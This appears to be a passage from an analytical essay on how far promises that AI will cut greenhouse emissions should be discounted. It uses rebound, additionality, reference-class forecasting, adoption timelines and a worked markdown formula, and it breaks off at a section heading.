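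In the December 2026 podcast *At least for now, AI is making climate change worse*, Roberts (2026) asked Holly Alpine and Chepeliev whether somebody else would step in if Microsoft stopped selling to oil companies. This is the additionality problem again. The model estimates the effect of the technology by comparing a world where oil companies have AI with one where they don't. One supplier's share of that effect is probably much smaller, because an oil company can hire another supplier or build the tools itself.

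The distinction between types of AI also applies to oil companies. Equinor says it primarily uses "traditional" machine learning on its operational data. If chatbots don't get credit for the savings from narrow tools, they shouldn't be blamed for the oil those tools find. But oil companies may be starting to use newer kinds of AI, since TotalEnergies has a partnership with the AI company Mistral to develop frontier models for exploration, and Abu Dhabi's ADNOC has signed a deal for AI agents from OpenAI.

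AI can look good or bad for the climate depending on the size of these estimates. Allianz subtracted the emissions of AI's own infrastructure from the IEA's 1.4 Gt of possible savings in 2035 and got a net saving of about 0.75 Gt. Subtracting the Alpine study's range as well would leave between a saving of 0.3 Gt and an increase of about 1 Gt. This comparison is rough because the studies use different baselines, and the 1.4 Gt saving depends on wide adoption that the IEA says is not happening.

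### A richer world emits more

In their 2026 book chapter *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, available as a preprint, Sterman and Turliuk argue that AI's largest effect on the climate will come through economic growth.

In the En-ROADS simulator, AI's own emissions add roughly 0.1°C of warming by 2100. Making AI four times as energy-efficient barely changes this, partly because cheaper AI attracts more use. Each 1,000 Gt of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so 0.1°C of warming takes about 220 Gt, or an average of 3 Gt a year for the rest of the century. That is some 15 times what data centres emit now, so the result must depend on AI growing for decades.

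Economic growth has a larger effect. If AI eventually raises the world's economic output by 25%, warming in 2100 rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C because of rebound across the whole economy. When Sterman asks students and executives what they would do with the money an electric car saves them, they often say they would take the family to Disney World. That trip can produce more emissions than the car avoided.

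The result assumes that governments adopt no strong new climate policies and, it seems, that emissions rise nearly in step with output. About 1.4°C of warming has already happened, so the simulator projects a further 1.9°C without AI-driven growth and 2.2°C with it, about 16% more. The 25% boost builds up gradually, so its average over the century is smaller.

### Do richer economies clean up faster?

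Many economists would object that rich countries have cut emissions while growing. The European Union's electricity demand has fallen by around 10% since 2008 while its economy has grown by roughly 24%, according to African Eye Report's *Nature Warns AI Energy Demand Could Undermine Decarbonisation*, which summarises a Nature article. Each unit of output therefore takes about 27% less electricity than in 2008. Emissions from the EU's power sector fell by about 600 million tonnes.

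To cancel a 25% rise in output, emissions per unit of output would have to be 20% lower than otherwise. Europe's record shows that a fall of that size is possible. But the simulator's baseline already includes some decline in emissions per unit of output, so the objection holds only if faster growth itself causes a further decline. That might happen if richer governments spent more on clean energy or companies replaced old equipment sooner. Europe is weak evidence for this, because its economy grew only a little over 1% a year and it had a carbon price and efficiency rules.

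Statistical studies have produced conflicting results on whether AI raises or lowers emissions. *Artificial intelligence and environmental sustainability*, a study of OECD countries, reviews earlier work. Some of the studies it covers link AI to lower emissions in Chinese cities and in various groups of countries, while others find harm, no effect, or an effect that changes over time. Places that adopt AI early tend to differ from others in wealth, industry and policy, so these comparisons can't easily isolate AI's effect.

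The IEA, like Sterman and Turliuk, estimates that AI-driven growth would cause a rebound. Because the IEA expects most of that growth to come in services, which need less energy, 0.3°C may be too high an estimate for a 25% boost to output. But many people who promise that AI will fix the climate also expect it to raise output by far more than 25%, so they need to explain how it would offset the additional emissions from that growth.

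### What if AI made nuclear power cheap?

Sterman also tested the optimists' hope by assuming that AI-generated ideas would halve the cost of new nuclear plants, as Walsh explains in *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?*. In this scenario, nuclear power grew much faster and displaced many coal and gas plants. But the climate benefit was negligible, because nuclear power also displaced solar and wind farms that companies would otherwise have built.

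Suppose cheap reactors supply an extra 100 TWh a year, but companies would otherwise have built enough wind and solar farms to supply 80 TWh of that. Only 20 TWh then replaces coal and gas. At about 0.7 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour for a mix of the two, the reactors avoid 14 million tonnes a year, not the 70 million they would avoid if all 100 TWh did. People would also use more electricity if it were cheaper. New reactors would not directly reduce emissions from oil in cars, methane from cattle or the burning of forests.

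The result depends on how the simulator treats competition between clean sources. Solar and wind farms can't supply power on a still winter night, so once they provide most of a grid's power, a new reactor is more likely to replace gas than to replace a wind farm. A modeller who gave more weight to such nights would find a larger benefit. The test also changed only one technology. If AI made storage, cement and steel cheaper as well, each could cut emissions that the others can't.

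Still, the finding matters for fusion, which would compete in the same market and arrive later. A breakthrough avoids emissions only to the extent that it replaces dirtier sources, and as solar and wind get cheaper, less of a new plant's output will replace them.

Delay also does harm, because data centres emit now and an invention avoids nothing until people have built it at scale. Sterman and Turliuk call the emissions in between a "carbon debt", and point out that offsetting them later won't undo the damage, since melted ice sheets don't refreeze. For data centres alone, the debt is small. Ten years at 0.2 Gt a year comes to 2 Gt, which warms the planet by about a thousandth of a degree, and an invention that avoided 0.5 Gt a year would offset it in four years. Ten years at the top of the Alpine study's range comes to 18 Gt, which the same invention would take 36 years to offset.

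## How far should a forecaster mark down such promises?

On middling assumptions, the expected saving from a promise that AI will save 5 GtCO2e a year is about 0.15 GtCO2e a year, a markdown of 97%. Generous assumptions raise the figure to 1.5 GtCO2e, and harsh ones reduce it to almost nothing. Much of the evidence has to come from the history of other technologies, because no promise that AI will cut emissions by a stated date has reached that date yet.

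The table scores the promises described so far, except the technology companies' pledges about their own emissions. The steps run from 1 (a prediction) to 5 (measured avoided emissions).

| Promise | Made | Due | Furthest step reached | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google will extend AI cooling to more data centres | 2016 | No date | 3, with energy savings measured at several sites | Partly met |
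| DeepMind might save 10% of Britain's energy | 2017 | No date | None | Too vague to score |
| PwC for Microsoft: AI could cut global emissions by 1.5 to 4% | 2019 | 2030 | No measured total | Not yet due |
| Helion will generate net electricity | 2021 | 2024 | 3, without net electricity | Not met |
| BCG and Google: AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% | 2021, with the due date added in 2023 | 2030 | No measured total | Not yet due |
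| Helion will supply Microsoft with fusion power | 2023 | 2028 | 3, without net electricity | Not yet due |
| DeepMind has found 2.2 million new materials | 2023 | At once | 1 for nearly all of them | Partly met |
| The A-Lab has made 41 new compounds | 2023 | At once | 2, but probably none was new | Not met |
| Microsoft has a battery electrolyte that needs 70% less lithium | 2024 | At once | 3, with very poor conductivity | Partly met |
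| Altman: AI will help fix the climate | 2024 | No date | None | Too vague to score |
| Gates: AI will pay for itself in emissions | 2024 | No date | No measured total | Too vague to score |
| Hassabis: AI's energy savings will dwarf its energy use | 2025 | No date | No measured total | Too vague to score |
| IEA: existing uses of AI could avoid 1.4 Gt of carbon dioxide a year | 2025 | 2035 | No measured total | Not yet due |
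| Stern and colleagues: AI could save 3.2 to 5.4 GtCO2e a year | 2025 | 2035 | No measured total | Not yet due |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems will show net energy gain | By 2025 | Before 2030 | Machine under construction | Not yet due |
| SuperC will find a room-temperature superconductor | By 2026 | 2033 | 2, but only near absolute zero | Not yet due |

Only five of the sixteen promises have an outcome, and one of those, Helion's, didn't depend on AI. The A-Lab's is the hardest to score. Its robots made materials close to most of their targets, so a more lenient scorer would call the promise "partly met".

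### What four cases can support

With so few cases, the plain success rate misleads. Four failures out of four would suggest that success is impossible, which nobody should conclude from four cases. A common correction is:

estimated success rate = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

The formula starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. None of the four AI promises with an outcome was fully met, so the estimate is 1/6, or 17%, with a 95% range of 0.5% to 52%. The estimate depends heavily on the definition of success. If "partly met" counts, three of the four succeeded and the estimate rises to 67%, with a range of 28% to 95%.

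The four are not a fair sample either. They became famous because the claims were large, and large claims are harder to meet. On the other hand, projects that fail quietly never get a press release, so they are missing from the sample. The table also has no row for weather forecasting or contrail avoidance, where AI has done well, because nobody attached a dated promise to them. Joshi's 154 claims would make a much bigger sample, but he recorded the evidence each source cited, not whether the saving happened.

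Larger tests help a great deal. The Florida physicists tried to make 34 predicted compounds and made eight, which gives an estimate of 9/36, or 25%, with a range of about 12 to 40%. That estimate is usable, but it covers only the step from prediction to laboratory.

### The outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in the 1970s that people forecast badly when they think only about the project in front of them. They imagine the steps, add up the time and leave out whatever they haven't thought of. Kahneman called this the inside view. A forecaster who takes the outside view ignores the details and looks at how similar projects turned out.

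Kahneman learned this from his own mistake, which *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel that expected to need 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had given up and none of the rest had finished in under seven years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and took eight years, and schools rarely used the result.

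Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster picks a group of similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project within that distribution. The group must be broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable to the new project.

Flyvbjerg's data show how large the correction can be. Passenger numbers on new railways averaged 51% below forecast, and construction costs averaged 45% above. Together those errors cut the benefit per pound spent to about a third of what the planners promised. The forecasts didn't improve over several decades, which suggests that the cause was bias, not poor data. In 2004 the UK Department for Transport began requiring planners to raise their cost estimates according to the record of similar projects.

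Some of the bias is honest optimism, and some is what Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters overstate benefits to win approval or money. Both probably apply to AI, since companies that raise capital and want permits for data centres gain from promising a large climate benefit. The method works against either bias, but promoters have little reason to apply it to their own forecasts, so outsiders have to.

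A forecaster can still use inside knowledge. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a five-step version that ends by correcting the forecaster's own estimate towards the average of the class:

corrected estimate = class average + reliability × (own estimate − class average)

The reliability of such judgements runs from 0, if they have never predicted anything, to 1, if they are always right. Suppose an engineer gives a new sorbent an 80% chance of working, similar projects succeeded 25% of the time, and reliability is 0.3. The corrected chance is 25% plus 0.3 times the 55-point gap between the two figures, or about 42%.

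### Which past cases are similar?

Older promises from the same industry are the closest match to the gigatonne claims. According to the *Materiality Assessment Review and Alignment with the SDG's* by the Global e-Sustainability Initiative (GeSI), an association of telecoms and computing companies, GeSI's 2008 report predicted that digital technology would help other industries and consumers avoid 7.8 GtCO2e by 2020, about 15% of expected global emissions. GeSI (2012) raised the estimate to 9.1 GtCO2e in 2020, or 16.5%. BCG produced the 2012 estimate, and Microsoft was one of the sponsors. BCG first gave the 5 to 10% figure for AI in a 2021 article.

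Both target dates have passed. The 2012 report expected emissions of 55 GtCO2e in 2020, so the full saving would have brought them down to about 46. The world emitted roughly 50 that year, even with the pandemic. If digital technology had caused the whole gap between expected and actual emissions, it would have delivered a little over half of the promised saving. But the pandemic, slower growth and cheaper wind and solar power all contributed, and no measurement shows that digital technology caused a large share. "Not met" is the fairest score for both promises, though an optimist could argue for "partly met".

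GeSI's *#SMARTer2030 ICT Solutions for 21st Century Challenges* (2015) estimated that ICT could save 20% of global emissions by 2030. Bieser et al. (2024) note that other researchers have criticised the estimate's method and validity.

These two expired promises come from the right kind of speaker, but two is a small sample, and they share a sponsor and a deadline. Energy technologies offer hundreds of cases, but most have nothing to do with AI. No single reference class is both large and similar to the promise being judged, so it makes more sense to break the promise into parts and find a class for each. A forecaster could use the Florida compounds to estimate the chance that a predicted material exists, and the history of wind turbines to estimate how long a new power source takes to spread.

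### How long do new energy technologies take?

*How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) traced 13 technologies from the first laboratory test to widespread use. It counted use as widespread once the amount in use reached 20% of its peak, usually in one early market. Where use was still growing, it took the latest figure as the peak.

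| Technology | Market | Invention | Widespread use | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat-screen (LCD) television | World | 1988 | 2008 | 20 |
| Lithium-ion batteries in consumer goods | World | 1979 | 2006 | 27 |
| Nuclear power | France | 1941 | 1980 | 39 |
| Wind power | Denmark | 1957 | 1997 | 40 |
| Combined-cycle gas turbines | UK | 1949 | 1995 | 46 |
| Solar panels connected to the grid | Germany | 1954 | 2009 | 55 |
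| Cars | United States | 1885 | 1954 | 69 |

The median was 32 years for all 13, 43 years for the four ways of generating electricity, and 27 years for the other products. Products that replaced something familiar, as flat screens did, spread faster than those that needed new infrastructure or habits.

These times are probably too short as a guide to climate benefits, because Gross and colleagues studied only technologies that succeeded, and usually only in a country that adopted them early. But rules can cause delays that better rules would avoid. European restrictions on burning gas in power stations held back gas turbines in Britain for 15 years, and once the restrictions ended, the turbines reached widespread use in five. Some researchers point to other fast changes, such as France's move to nuclear power and Brazil's to biofuel in cars. Critics reply that most fast changes involved technology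 that was already mature elsewhere or that gave buyers an obvious advantage.

Other estimates are similar. Axios' *The long road to clean energy innovation* (2020) reports an IEA estimate that a new technology takes 18 to more than 100 years to get from its first prototype to 1% of the market in the country that adopts it first. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites an average adoption lag of 44 years across many countries and technologies.

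The most recent evidence comes from the IEA's guide to 640 energy technologies. According to the IEA's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026), about 40% of the nearly 400 designs that were not yet on sale have moved up at least one step since 2020, such as from a large prototype to a demonstration. If that pace held, a design would take about ten years on average to move up one step, and a proven concept is three steps from being a product on sale. Only 3% of the technologies moved up two steps in five years. The IEA recorded 50 upgrades in 2025 alone.

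A technology can reach the market and still find few buyers. Only 20% of the technologies that were commercially available in 2020 have progressed further since. About 115 are available but hardly used, and almost 80 of those have been that way for more than five years. The IEA blames weak demand more than weak technology, because buyers often gain nothing by choosing the lower-emission option.

Slow adoption limits what AI can achieve by speeding up invention. For the four power technologies, the median time was 24 years from invention to the first commercial units, and another 19 years to widespread use. Even if AI eliminated the first stage, a power source invented in 2026 would not reach widespread use in its first country until about 2045 if the second stage took the median time. AI might shorten the second stage too, for example by making factories cheaper to build, but that would need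 its own evidence.

### The markdown as a product

To turn a claim into a forecast, multiply it by four factors:

expected yearly saving = claimed saving × chance it works × share deployed by the date × additionality × (1 − rebound)

The forecaster should check *the claimed saving* before multiplying, and replace it if better data exist. BCG put the saving at 5 to 10% of world emissions, while the two clients it described had cut theirs by 1 to 3%.

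*The chance it works* depends mostly on the kind of promise. Software that runs chillers already works, so its chance is close to 100%. A predicted material has perhaps a one-in-four chance of existing, based on the Florida evidence, and if it does exist, it must still perform well in a device at a tolerable price.

*The share deployed* is the part of the possible market that uses the technology by the date in question. Airline dispatchers who could choose a contrail-avoiding plan approved it for 15% of flights. The IEA's 115 unused technologies suggest that low shares are common, and the IEA saw no momentum towards wide use of AI in energy.

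*Additionality* has the weakest evidence. *How realistic are claims about the benefits of using digital technologies* reviews studies of how digital tools cut emissions and finds that most don't explain their choice of baseline, which can inflate the benefit. But Luo and colleagues' cooling trials tested AI against a well-tuned conventional controller, so cutting their saving for additionality would correct for the same problem twice.

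*Rebound* has been studied much more. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviews 33 studies that estimate rebound across a whole economy. Most put it at 50% or more, meaning that at least half of the expected energy saving disappears. The review doesn't average the estimates because the studies use very different methods. Rebound is probably larger for savings that cost nothing, because they leave people with money to spend on other things that use energy. Where the grid is clean, it should be smaller for emissions than for energy. It also applies to some promises more than others. A fusion plant that replaces a coal plant saves no energy, so it would cause rebound only by making electricity cheaper.

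Delay needs a separate step, because the climate responds to the total amount emitted over time:

cumulative saving by year H = yearly saving × (H − start year)

This treats the technology as if it reached its full share at once. Technologies build up gradually, so the start year should be roughly the middle of the build-up, not the year of the first sale.

### A worked example

This example starts from a claimed saving of 5 GtCO2e a year, near the top of both BCG's range and Stern's. The values below are illustrative judgements guided by the evidence above, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

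| | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claimed saving, GtCO2e a year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Chance it works | 10% | 40% | 80% | 8 |
| Share deployed | 10% | 30% | 60% | 6 |
| Additionality | 30% | 50% | 80% | 2.7 |
| Share left after rebound | 30% | 50% | 80% | 2.7 |
| **Expected saving, GtCO2e a year** | 0.0045 | 0.15 | 1.5 | about 340 |
| Start year | 2045 | 2035 | 2030 | |
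| **Total saving by 2050, GtCO2e** | 0.02 | 2.3 | 31 | |

In the middle column, adjusting for the chance that the technology works cuts the claimed 5 GtCO2e a year to 2. Adjusting for deployment cuts that to 0.6, for additionality to 0.3, and for rebound to 0.15. Over the 15 years from 2035 to 2050, the total is 2.3 GtCO2e, about two weeks of the world's current emissions. Taking the claim at face value from 2030 would give 100 GtCO2e by 2050.

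An expected saving is an average over possible outcomes and may not match any of them. With a 40% chance of working, the technology would most likely save nothing, but if it works it would save about 0.38 GtCO2e a year. The formula also leaves out the emissions that AI adds, which the guests on Roberts's podcast put at up to 1.8 Gt a year through the energy industry alone.

The chance of working matters most in this example because its high value is eight times its low one. The share deployed has the second-largest effect. The start year can change the 2050 total by a factor of four, and delaying it from 2035 to 2045 reduces the total as much as cutting the share deployed from 30% to 10%. People argue more about additionality and rebound, which have smaller effects.

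The main source of doubt depends on the kind of promise. Engineers already know that AI can control heating in offices and could install it this year, so nearly all the doubt is about how many buildings will use it. For a new sorbent, the main doubts are whether it will work and how long it will take, and a good laboratory test would improve the forecast more than any amount of market research.

### When the factors move together

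Multiplying the averages is correct only if the factors are independent, and they rarely are. Suppose a technology turns out either cheap or expensive, with equal chances. If it is cheap, it has a 70% chance of working well enough to sell, and half the market adopts it. If it is expensive, both figures are 10%. The averages are 40% and 30%, the same as in the middle column, and multiplying them gives 12%. But the true average is 18%, halfway between 35% (70% × 50%) and 1% (10% × 10%), so multiplying the averages understates the saving by a third.

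Widely deployed tools tend to have lower additionality, because companies are quick to adopt a tool that saves them money and would probably have bought something similar anyway. Suppose half the market adopts a profitable tool and 20% of its saving is additional, while a tenth of the market adopts an unprofitable one and 80% of its saving is additional. If the two are equally likely, average adoption is 30% and average additionality is 50%, and multiplying them gives 15%. The correct figure, found by multiplying adoption by additionality for each tool and then averaging, is 9%, so the simple product is too high in this case.

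The forecaster should estimate each factor given the ones before it. For adoption, that means estimating how widely the technology will spread *if it works*. In the cheap-or-expensive case that share is 45%, and 40% × 45% gives the correct 18%. The forecaster should likewise estimate additionality at that level of deployment and rebound at that price.

The low and high columns of the worked example also need care. If each of the four low values had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, all four would occur together only once in 10,000 cases. Such extremes are more common when the factors move together, but the two columns are still outer limits and should not be read as the likely range.

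### Does multiplying always give a small number?

A sceptic can always get a small number by adding conditions. Ten conditions that are each 80% likely leave a combined chance of 11%. In 2000 a sceptic could have used this method to make solar power's success look improbable. Solar now generates more than 2,000 TWh a year, which avoids roughly 1 GtCO2e, several times the middle result above.

This is a sound objection to long lists. It is weaker against four factors that each have some evidence, particularly if each one depends on those before it. For example, once solar panels had become cheap, wide deployment was no longer unlikely. But solar is also a winner chosen with hindsight. A markdown should be right on average over all the technologies that looked promising in 2000, including the forgotten ones.

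The formula can only lower a claim or leave it unchanged, because every factor is at most 100%. But claims are sometimes too low. BCG and the IEA both left breakthroughs out of their estimates, and a forecaster who only marks claims down will miss them.

GeSI's expired promise offers a rough check on the formula that doesn't rely on multiplying. Emissions in 2020 were about 5 GtCO2e below the 2012 forecast. If digital technology accounted for a tenth of that gap, it delivered 5 or 6% of what GeSI promised, and if it accounted for half, it delivered about 27%. Both figures fall between the middle column, which keeps 3% of the claim, and the high column, which keeps 31%. The formula therefore doesn't look far too harsh, although the middle column may be a little too strict for tools that already work.

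### Rare large successes

A few successes can outweigh all the failures combined. In the IEA's guide, lithium-ion batteries and the technologies they made possible, such as electric vehicles and charging networks, account for almost half of all the entries that have reached large-scale deployment in the past five years. Someone who judged energy research in 1990 by its typical project would have missed lithium-ion batteries, the project that mattered most.

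Reference classes handle such cases badly. Flyvbjerg accepts that the outside view may fail to predict outcomes that lie beyond all precedent, and that a good class is harder to find for unfamiliar technology. The safest course is to give the rare success a line of its own. Suppose there is a small chance that AI leads to something that cuts emissions by 20 GtCO2e a year, after allowing for deployment, additionality and rebound:

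| Chance of the breakthrough | Added to the expected saving, GtCO2e a year | Total with the middle estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 1.15 |

If the breakthrough has a 5% chance of happening, it accounts for nearly all of the expected saving, and careful estimates of the other factors hardly matter. If the chance is 0.1%, a forecaster can ignore the breakthrough. Nobody has the evidence to tell these chances apart. A forecaster would need about 300 comparable promises, none of which produced a breakthrough, to conclude with 95% confidence that the chance was below 1%.

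So a person who believes in the 5% can defend a very large expected benefit, and the scorecard can't disprove that belief. But a forecaster can still ask what the breakthrough would be and whether its benefit would remain after accounting for the other factors. In the En-ROADS simulator, even an invention that halved the cost of nuclear power had a negligible effect on the climate.

Delay also makes the argument weaker for the next few decades. If the breakthrough has a 1% chance and would take full effect in 2045, it adds 1 GtCO2e to the expected total by 2050, on top of the 2.3 in the middle column. By 2070 it adds 5 GtCO2e and roughly doubles the total, but only if the world still emits enough in 2070 for a cut of 20 GtCO2e to be possible.

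The weight a forecaster should give a rare success depends on who is using the forecast. Flyvbjerg advises an investor with many projects to budget for the typical outcome of each, because savings on some will pay for overruns on others. A planner with a single project and no spare money should budget for a worse outcome. Venture investors such as Andrew Beebe, who defended AI's climate benefits in Heatmap, have many projects, so a 1% chance of an enormous success is worth paying for. A government that sets a carbon budget is like the planner with a single project. If it counts on a breakthrough with a 1% chance, then 99 times out of 100 it will have to find the missing emissions cuts elsewhere, starting later than it could have.

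## Does the record of past AI tell us what much stronger AI will do?

The record of past AI is only a partial guide to what much stronger AI will do. Most of the promises scored so far relied on AI much weaker than today's, and people who forecast AI's abilities have mostly guessed too low. But most of the discount on such promises comes from what happens after a discovery, and much of the evidence for that comes from wind turbines, reactors and gas plants that spread without AI. Stronger AI is a good reason to raise the estimated chance of a useful discovery, but it changes the rest of the estimate only if it also speeds up building and selling things.

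### Forecasters have underestimated AI

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts of AI progress, including Todd's own. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
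| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
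| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, asked in December 2024) | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026, which is not yet formally validated |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None by now (most forecasters) | None so far |

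Company leaders were the exception. They were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress, wasn't far off. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, later raised that estimate to about 75%. A forecaster who took the boldest predictions about AI's abilities and cut the pace by a third would have done well, whereas the middle estimate for climate promises cuts them by 97%.

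Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven that carry a million-dollar prize, though formal validation could take several years. A month later the company released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, some with proofs that a computer can check. Todd had given such a breakthrough a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt had predicted it in July 2025, a forecast the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Schmidt has also said he would bet on AI to solve the climate problem, so it would be unwise to dismiss that bet just because it sounds extravagant.

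But forecasters were right about the wider economy. Their underestimates were mostly of scores that a computer can grade, or of sales of products delivered over the internet. Cutting emissions by a billion tonnes is more like changing GDP than raising a benchmark score, because millions of people and companies have to do something differently.

### Why discovery might speed up

In June 2025, Altman predicted in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out new insights, and AI has since done so in mathematics. He also asked what would happen if AI could do ten years of research in one. He suggested that once people had built the first million humanoid robots, the robots could mine minerals, drive lorries and run factories to build more robots and chip plants. If that happened, the history of turbines and reactors would be a poor guide to how long new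 technology takes to spread. But the first million robots would still have to come from ordinary factories, and Altman gave no date for them.

Amodei makes a more careful case. He guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten, mainly because a few people make most of the big discoveries, often years later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. A larger number of brilliant researchers would probably have seen its use sooner. In a paragraph on climate change, Amodei expects AI to improve carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat, and to make cutting emissions "far less costly and disruptive".

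Amodei's essay also gives some of the best reasons to expect slower progress in energy than in medicine. He says the speed of the outside world is one limit on what intelligence can do, and gives hardware and materials science as examples. New drugs generally reach patients once companies have developed them, but regulation and public fear held back nuclear power even though it worked. Amodei thinks the technologies that get stuck tend to depend on collective political decisions, while people usually adopt what they can choose for themselves. By that test, a better car battery has good prospects, and a new type of reactor has worse ones.

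Andrew Beebe argued in Heatmap in September 2026 that AI's future climate benefits are worth the risks, though he said the data-centre boom's carbon emissions were worse than its financial cost. In an interview for CleanTechies' *Why Every Company Will Decarbonize & The Climate Investment Arbitrage*, he said that AI was "making more of science accessible sooner". He has a stake in this, since he led a $30 million funding round for Zanskar, a company that uses AI to look for geothermal energy, according to Latitude Media's *AI-fueled geothermal and the edge of the possible*. But Zanskar is a good example for his case, because engineers already know how to build geothermal plants and can use a correct prediction of where to drill without waiting for a new material or a new kind of machine.

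### A proof is easier to check than a power plant

Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT and co-founded Periodic Labs with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, attributes AI's fast progress in programming and mathematics to the fact that software can reliably check every attempt, by running a program's tests or checking each line of a formal proof. But to find out whether a new alloy cracks when it is hot, somebody has to make it and heat it.

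Published research is a poor substitute for those experiments, as Fedus explains in Sina's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026). Two groups can run the same experiment and reach different conclusions. Papers leave out details of how the researchers made a material, and almost nobody publishes failures, so a model trained on papers learns that nearly everything works. Fedus runs a laboratory business, so he has an interest in making this argument, but it fits the results of a test by Discovered Materials. In that test, language models found more than 500 promising materials by calculation but only one plausible recipe.

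Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to change society a great deal, but at a pace set by how fast people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the world.

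Sceptics often answer the claim that AI will cure most diseases by pointing out that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but also ask how researchers and regulators could make the trials faster. The equivalent question in energy is how to speed up planning permission and grid connections. Some of the answers don't need AI. For example, gas turbines spread in Britain once Europe stopped restricting gas-fired power.

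Sterman and Turliuk are more pessimistic about timing. As Walsh summarises their argument, after an invention people still have to run pilot projects, raise capital, win over local communities, and build factories and supply chains that can serve the whole world. They also point out that very little of today's AI works on climate problems, so a general gain in ability won't automatically go to energy research. Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026) argues that better technology may not change politics quickly enough, in response to a suggestion by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that AI might offer a solution to the climate crisis.

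### Which steps could get shorter?

Stronger AI would affect the five steps from a prediction to a measured cut in emissions very unevenly.

AI already makes predictions quickly. Microsoft's search for a battery electrolyte took 80 hours, in a project that needed about six months of laboratory work. Making the search ten times faster would have saved three days. Stronger AI would help more by making better predictions, for example by rejecting crystals whose atoms would mix at random.

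General models have begun to help with physical experiments at the stage of *laboratory proof*. Soon after Periodic set up a small laboratory, its scientists said they couldn't make sense of all the data it produced. In September 2026 the company released Periodic Neon, a model with about a trillion parameters that it had trained further on its own laboratory data. The model interprets X-ray diffraction patterns, and it beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test that Periodic designed. This matters because misread X-ray patterns were the main reason the compounds the A-Lab claimed as new turned out not to be.

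Neither example is a measured speed-up. No published study seems to compare laboratories, or projects within one laboratory, with and without a general model in charge of the experiments. The MIT study of materials researchers appeared to fill a similar gap until the university disowned it.

*A working device or pilot* often takes time because engineers are testing how long it lasts. Suppose a grid battery has to survive 6,000 eight-hour cycles. The full test takes five and a half years, and testing a hundred batteries at once makes the result more reliable but no faster. Engineers can run cells hot to age them faster, or predict their lifetime from the first few hundred cycles, and AI could improve those predictions. A bank lending money for a power station may still want to see the full test.

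Altman and his critics disagree about one step, *sale at scale*. AI could help to design factories and draft permit applications, and capable robots could make construction cheaper, but AI can't make a town accept a pipeline or give a steelmaker a reason to pay more for cleaner steel. The IEA lists low-emission technologies that are on sale but hardly used, which suggests that a lack of buyers is often the obstacle.

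*Measurement* depends on the calendar. A heating system needs a winter of meter readings, however clever the software that analyses them.

Some arithmetic shows why the later steps matter so much:

total time = (years to first commercial units / speed-up) + years to widespread use

For the power technologies that Gross and colleagues studied, the median was 24 years for the first stage and 19 for the second, which adds up to 43. If AI made the first stage ten times as fast, the total would fall to about 21 years. If the first stage took no time, the total would still be 19 years. Shortening the second stage by a third would save another six years, more than twice as much as going from a tenfold speedup to an instant first stage.

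If stronger AI doubled the chance that a technology works, from the middle estimate of 40% to 80%, and brought its start forward from 2035 to 2030, the expected saving from a claimed 5 GtCO2e a year would rise from 0.15 to 0.3 GtCO2e a year. The total saved by 2050 would rise from 2.3 to 6 GtCO2e. The expected annual saving would still be 94% below the claim. Doubling the share deployed as well would reduce this markdown to 88%, provided that faster economic growth didn't increase the rebound.

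### How much of this needs frontier models?

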